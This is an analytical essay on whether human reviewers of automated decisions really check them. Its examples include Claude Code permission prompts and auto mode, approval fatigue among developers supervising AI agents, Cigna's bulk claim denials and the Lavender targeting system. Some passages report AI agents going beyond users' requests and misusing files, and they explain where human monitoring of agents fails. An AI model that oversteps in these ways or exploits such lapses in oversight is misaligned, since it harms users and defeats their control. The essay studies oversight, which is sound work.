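A lenient reviewer recognises errors but rejects only the clearest ones. As with Anna and Ben, a specialist can tell such a reviewer from someone who approves by default by re-examining the files each has rejected. Most of the lenient reviewer's rejections will be justified, while the few decisions the default approver rejected will mostly have been correct.

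Justified trust is harder to distinguish from default approval, because a reviewer with good reason to skip a check also accepts right and wrong decisions at the same rate. Trust is justified if there is evidence, such as an audit, that errors are too rare to be worth looking for, and if the reviewer starts checking again when the software changes or the stakes rise. A reviewer in default approval would keep approving without checking even then.

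A reviewer who finds no errors may have poor evidence that the software is accurate. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, a caseworker who catches 80% of errors has less than a 2% chance of finding none in 100 files, so finding none would be a good reason to think the software had improved. A caseworker who catches 14% of errors has about an even chance of finding none. Less careful review makes the software look more accurate, which gives the reviewer a reason to check even less carefully.

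People often use "approval fatigue" for both tiredness and habituation, which is the weakening of a response because the same thing keeps happening. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* explicitly excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles from its definition of habituation. To tell the two apart, an office could interrupt a long run of benefit files with a different kind of check. A habituated caseworker should do well on it, while a tired one would probably do badly because tiredness should affect whatever they do next. A break is a less useful test because it might help both.

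Reviewers can also be alert and still check the wrong things. In the experiment mentioned earlier, many of the 36 participants ran generic checks on an AI programmer's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that they fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although the longer time includes fixing it. When they caught the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

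### One dangerous command among many

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before running many of those commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans, so an automated check now reviews the commands instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

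Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′). For illustration, the table uses a false-alarm rate of 3%, the share of permission prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | d′ with a 3% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Early in a session | about 17% | 0.9 |
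| After 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.2 |

On these figures, testers who had seen 50 prompts were close to default approval. But the 3% comes from different people working on their own projects, and some of their rejections were surely justified. The testers' false-alarm rate may also have changed during the session. If it fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.9, and the testers became more lenient without getting worse at recognising danger. Some such shift is likely, since people are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

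The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to show it. If the vendor based the timing on elapsed time, testers who clicked faster would have been more likely to have already seen 50 prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode. The setting was also artificial. The testers may have been careless because none of their own projects were at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published no response times, so we can't tell whether the testers misjudged the dangerous command or never read it. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude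 Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, he asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In ordinary use, people accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently haven't stopped reviewing altogether. The gap doesn't prove that they review plans better, because plans may be wrong more often and people can reject a plan to ask for changes. Plans may also be easier to judge than commands, since users know what they want the agent to do. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so the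 97% leaves out many people who have given up on them.

The study compares auto mode with what testers typically did, which may be far from the best that people can do. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. At the time, auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

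People have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. They rejected 59.6% of the extra actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, for a d′ of about 1.8, and took about eight seconds per prompt. These figures may understate their judgment, because some of the extra actions were arguably welcome. For example, 88% of the group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

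Yan's experiment used only 18 prompts, which described familiar actions in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved scrutiny. Threats were about as common in an informal browser game where players decided whether to approve an agent's commands and knew to expect threats. The average player caught two-thirds of them, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

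### Code reviewers who approve more with experience

Evidence from real work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts and pooled the results.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
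|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

(The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict.) The median time from code submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of that time was probably spent in the queue, so these figures don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

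In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. The agents were not submitting smaller changes either.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates across the 11,429 reviews. Experience may have taught reviewers that the agents' code deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on.

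The study did not measure code quality, so the rise in the approval rate from 28% to 42% could mean that the code improved or that reviewers became less strict. Suppose that 36% of submissions were good at first, and that reviewers approved 60% of good code and 10% of bad code, which gives the 28% rate. If the share of good submissions then rose to 65%, the rate would reach 42% without any change in the reviewers. It would also reach 42% if the code stayed the same and reviewers began to approve 33% of bad submissions. Counting the defects later found in approved code would help to decide between these explanations.

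Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of reviews were approvals, so any drift towards default approval was far from complete.

### Why people stop reading

Some people say they have stopped reading prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may be higher, since people may not notice the change or want to admit it.

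Familiarity was the main reason review turned into default approval. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Others blamed deadlines or the number of requests, and one complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. Some relaxed because the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, so their trust may well have been justified.

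More than three-quarters of the survey respondents said they paid closer attention to requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do, their decisions still contain information about the actions that matter most.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since frequent users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

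Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. General carelessness therefore can't explain why people click through prompts.

Sometimes an approval prompt gives people nothing useful to read. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused files or were able to. How users approved actions was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what it will do. Reading such a prompt for a minute may be no better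 for spotting danger than reading it for a second, and people will soon learn that reading is a waste of time.

Approvals given without reading can mislead anyone who learns from them. Salerno and colleagues warn that software which predicts a user's wishes from past approvals may learn from fatigue or deadlines instead of preferences. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a similar concern that if AI is trained on people's responses, poor oversight could shape the next system.

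### Habituation to warnings

Security researchers studied the same problem before coding agents existed. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how responses to warnings weaken with repetition, both in the brain and in behaviour. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

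At the average reading speed, a person can read 60 words in 15 seconds and 8 words in 2 seconds. Someone who has already read a message loses nothing by skipping an identical copy, but a permission prompt can contain a different command each time, even though the window looks the same. People may even ignore a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications, according to research cited in *When information security depends on font size*.

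Warnings can still affect behavior despite habituation. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports experiments on mobile payments in which fraud warnings made people respond more slowly. This suggests the warnings interrupted a routine, but the slowdown alone doesn't show that people made better decisions.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants tested by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the program just before had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one faultless program came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure, so the effect needs to be tested in a larger study.

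Telling participants how they had done may have helped more. Halfway through the session, they saw their results on the first three programs, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% before the feedback to 51% after it. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

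## Does a review lasting seconds show that no one reviewed?

Critics of automated decisions often cite very short review times as proof that nobody reviewed the cases. Their argument has four premises:

1. A sign-off adds information only if it depends on evidence about the case.
2. Taking in that evidence requires some minimum time.
3. The log records how long the reviewer spent on the case.
4. That time was shorter than the minimum.

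If all four are true, the reviewer was as likely to sign a wrong decision as a right one, so the signature adds no information, though the decision may still be right.

The first premise follows from the test of whether hit and false-alarm rates differ. The others are factual claims, and each can be false in a real case.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews for some cheap tests and treatments. Software checked each bill against a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If the procedure wasn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

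Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches and never saw the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna called the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Before PXDX, processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim without looking at it was often cheaper. The requirement for a doctor's review therefore protected some patients whose claims no doctor reviewed, until bulk signatures removed that protection. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

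Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PXDX was simple software that matched billing codes for about 50 low-cost procedures against the company's published coverage policies, and that most of these claims were paid automatically. The company said that denials came after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that they made up less than 1% of its claims. It also said that most patients paid nothing extra because doctors in its network were not supposed to bill them for a denied service.

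Most of the reply defends the software's decisions. Even if they were all correct, it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added to the code match.

### Could some claims have had a proper review?

An average review time can hide a few long reviews among many short ones, as it did for the caseworker who read 80 files properly and accepted 120 unread.

But an average also limits how many long reviews there can be. Since no review takes less than zero seconds, the share of cases that received at least *m* seconds can't exceed the average time divided by *m*.

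| Average time per case | Most that could have had 10 seconds | Most that could have had 1 minute | Most that could have had 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (Cigna's denials) | 12% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20 seconds | no limit | 33% | 8% |
| 126 seconds (the caseworker) | no limit | no limit | 53% |

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is enough for 1,500 four-minute reviews if the doctors spent no time on the other 298,500 claims. This objection could therefore apply to about half of the caseworker's files but almost none of Cigna's. A log of individual review times would show which files it applies to.

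The 1.2-second figure could be wrong, since Cigna has not explained how it measured the time, but the number of denials also limits how long the reviews could have taken. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim could have received at most 9.5 seconds on average, and at most 4% of them could have received four minutes.

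### A judgment made in advance

Perhaps someone made the judgment earlier, when writing the rule. If the law requires claims to arrive within 30 days, nobody needs to reconsider the deadline for each late claim. Cigna could likewise argue that its doctors had already decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX with his team, told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

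This is the best defence of the denials, and it works unless a patient's file contains a good reason for an exception that the rule doesn't cover. It doesn't justify the individual signature, because a doctor who signs whatever the rule produces adds nothing to the result.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still reached a decision the outside reviewer disagreed with, so a longer review would not necessarily have helped.

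One case can't show how often the list was wrong, and appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would reverse only 15,000 of 300,000 denials. Independent doctors would need to read the full files for a random sample of denied claims to settle whether the rule was sound, and Cigna would need to disclose the medical reasons for each entry on its list.

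### When a few seconds are enough

Experiments with mammograms show that a trained reader can learn something from a glance. A quick review can therefore be informative when the evidence is on the screen and the reviewer has learned what errors look like. But Cigna's doctors could not have taken into account patient records that they never opened.

Cigna's doctors might have seen the procedure and diagnosis. At normal speed, 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words, such as "vitamin D test, bone pain". A doctor who read those words could in principle notice that the software had matched the codes incorrectly. But at 50 claims in 10 seconds, each claim gets a fifth of a second, which is about how long people take to see a simple display and press a key. Cigna could test whether its doctors notice anything by planting some incorrectly matched claims in a batch.

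The log may also miss work that a reviewer did elsewhere, as with the supervisor who read a file on Monday and approved it in ten seconds on Tuesday. A doctor may read the records in one program and sign in another. Notes and records of who opened the file, and when, would be evidence of such work. But for PXDX, Muney said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed the claims, and the doctor with 121,000 denials did not have time to read many files in any program.

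The evidence against the PXDX signatures is therefore strong. It comes from the company's own documents, its former employees and simple arithmetic, and none of the objections accounts for more than a small share of the denials.

### Four minutes per case

Cigna's doctors had much more time for other decisions, such as whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that the company's monthly dashboard listed a "handle time" of four minutes for these requests, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions. Debby Day, a former medical director, said doctors were supposed to take no longer than this, but Cigna said the figures were the average times its doctors took.

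Day usually received cases that a nurse had marked for denial or was unsure about. She said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, which people at the company called "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term and wouldn't tolerate the practice.

Day found serious mistakes by working more slowly. In one case, a nurse had recommended against paying for an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had a hip injury. In another, the file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.

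A reviewer who opens the right page can notice either mistake in four minutes, so the argument from minimum time can't show that a four-minute review is empty. Four minutes might still be too short for a complicated case. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, which would have been some evidence of quality, but she said nobody would tell her.

The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. The reporters could reproduce most of the scores by multiplying the number of cases a doctor handled by the time allotted to each, then dividing by the hours worked. Cigna put Day on a plan that required a score of at least 70% and said she could lose her job if she failed. If the reporters' formula is right, a doctor who handled only advance requests could reach 70% by averaging 5.7 minutes per case, which is longer than the four minutes allotted but includes meetings and any other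 work. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate and that the company did not use the dashboard to track individual doctors' speed.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. Officers reportedly checked little more than whether the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

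The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the relevant legal definition.

If the allegation is true, the check may have added a little information. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who rejects all the women and approves all the men catches 10 errors and lets 90 through. The chance that an approved target is wrong falls from 10% to 9.1%. So a 20-second check could catch one kind of mistake and still leave 90 of the 100 wrongly marked people in as much danger as before.

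The 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check of a few hundred targets. Such a check estimates how often the system is wrong, but it can't identify the mistakes among the other targets. An army can't undo a lethal error the way an insurer can reverse a wrongly denied claim on appeal.

The weakest premise is the one about the record, because the 20 seconds is an officer's recollection and there is no public log to compare it with. If another analyst had already spent an hour on the same target, the short check would have been only the last step. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need records of what everyone involved had examined, which the army has not published, and would need to re-examine a random sample of approved targets.

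### What the rules say about time

Recent rules and guidance recognise that reviewers need time, but none of those described here appears to set a minimum in seconds or minutes.

The EDPS advised organisations in 2025 to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", and noted that the amount depends on the decision. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The EDPS also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which staff sent out automated debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS doesn't claim to interpret the law in this guidance, so organisations can ignore it.

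In the UK, a significant decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The organisation must then provide certain safeguards. A hasty signature therefore doesn't make a decision unlawful in itself, but it may not exempt the organisation from providing them.

The ICO consulted on new draft guidance in March 2026. Under its tests, as Leiu (2026) summarises them in *Automated decision-making*, a trained person with the power to change the decision must review each case before the decision takes effect, and the organisation must keep records. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, spot checks are not enough.

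Those records matter because organisations' own accounts reveal little. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. A company could have answered that it checked even if its staff clicked "accept" every two seconds.

Colorado has gone furthest in asking for evidence. Its attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If software gives a job applicant a score and the employer sees it before deciding, Colorado presumes that the score influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

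- independently reviewed substantial information other than the score
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority and expertise for such a review.

A manager who interviewed the candidates and read their work samples could probably rebut the presumption, but one who simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not.

Employers can also point to a decision that went against the software. This is weak evidence of review, because even Ben, who rejects decisions at random, sometimes disagrees with the software.

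If a rejected applicant in Colorado asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review, without help from AI, within 45. Those deadlines don't prevent the reviewer from waiting until day 44 and spending ten seconds on the case. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also specify when companies can refuse a request. According to Staney, a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

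California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, set a three-part test that doesn't mention time. It covers whether the reviewer understood the output, analysed it along with other relevant information, and had the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The person affected may learn very little about the review. In an August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law suggested telling a scholarship applicant that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The applicant can't tell from this whether the reviewer spent a second or an hour. In its comment on the draft, *Making review rights usable*, Contestability asked for records of what reviewers had actually considered.

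### Should the law set a minimum time?

A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce because an inspector could check it against a log without medical knowledge. It would rule out 1.2-second denials and give doctors like Day something to cite if a manager told them to work faster. Under the "time reasonably necessary" standard, the regulator and the company have to argue about every type of case.

Longer reviews would be expensive. Four minutes for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. The dashboard covered just over 70 doctors. Cigna could avoid much of that expense by paying the small claims, as it once did. At a benefits office, longer reviews might instead make people wait longer for correct payments. The technology trade group NetChoice also warned Colorado that requiring too much human involvement could bring back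 inconsistencies that good software reduces.

A bigger problem is that no single minimum time suits every case. One minute is far too short for a 40-page file and longer than needed to compare two dates. Reviewers can also evade a minimum. A doctor could open 50 claims in 50 browser tabs, wait one minute and sign them all, and the log would show a one-minute review for each.

A workload limit, like the US limit of 100 cervical smears a day, is harder to evade this way and lets reviewers spend more time on difficult cases. The Cigna doctor with 121,000 denials averaged about 3,000 per working day. But a workload limit doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the evidence either.

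A minimum review time would be more useful as a trigger for investigation. An organisation could test its reviewers on files with known answers to find the shortest time in which they do better than chance. A regulator could then presume that any faster sign-off added no information, and let the organisation rebut this with evidence, as Colorado does with scores. The supervisor who approved a file in ten seconds could produce Monday's notes. A doctor who had signed 50 denials in ten seconds would need to show when anyone had read the files.
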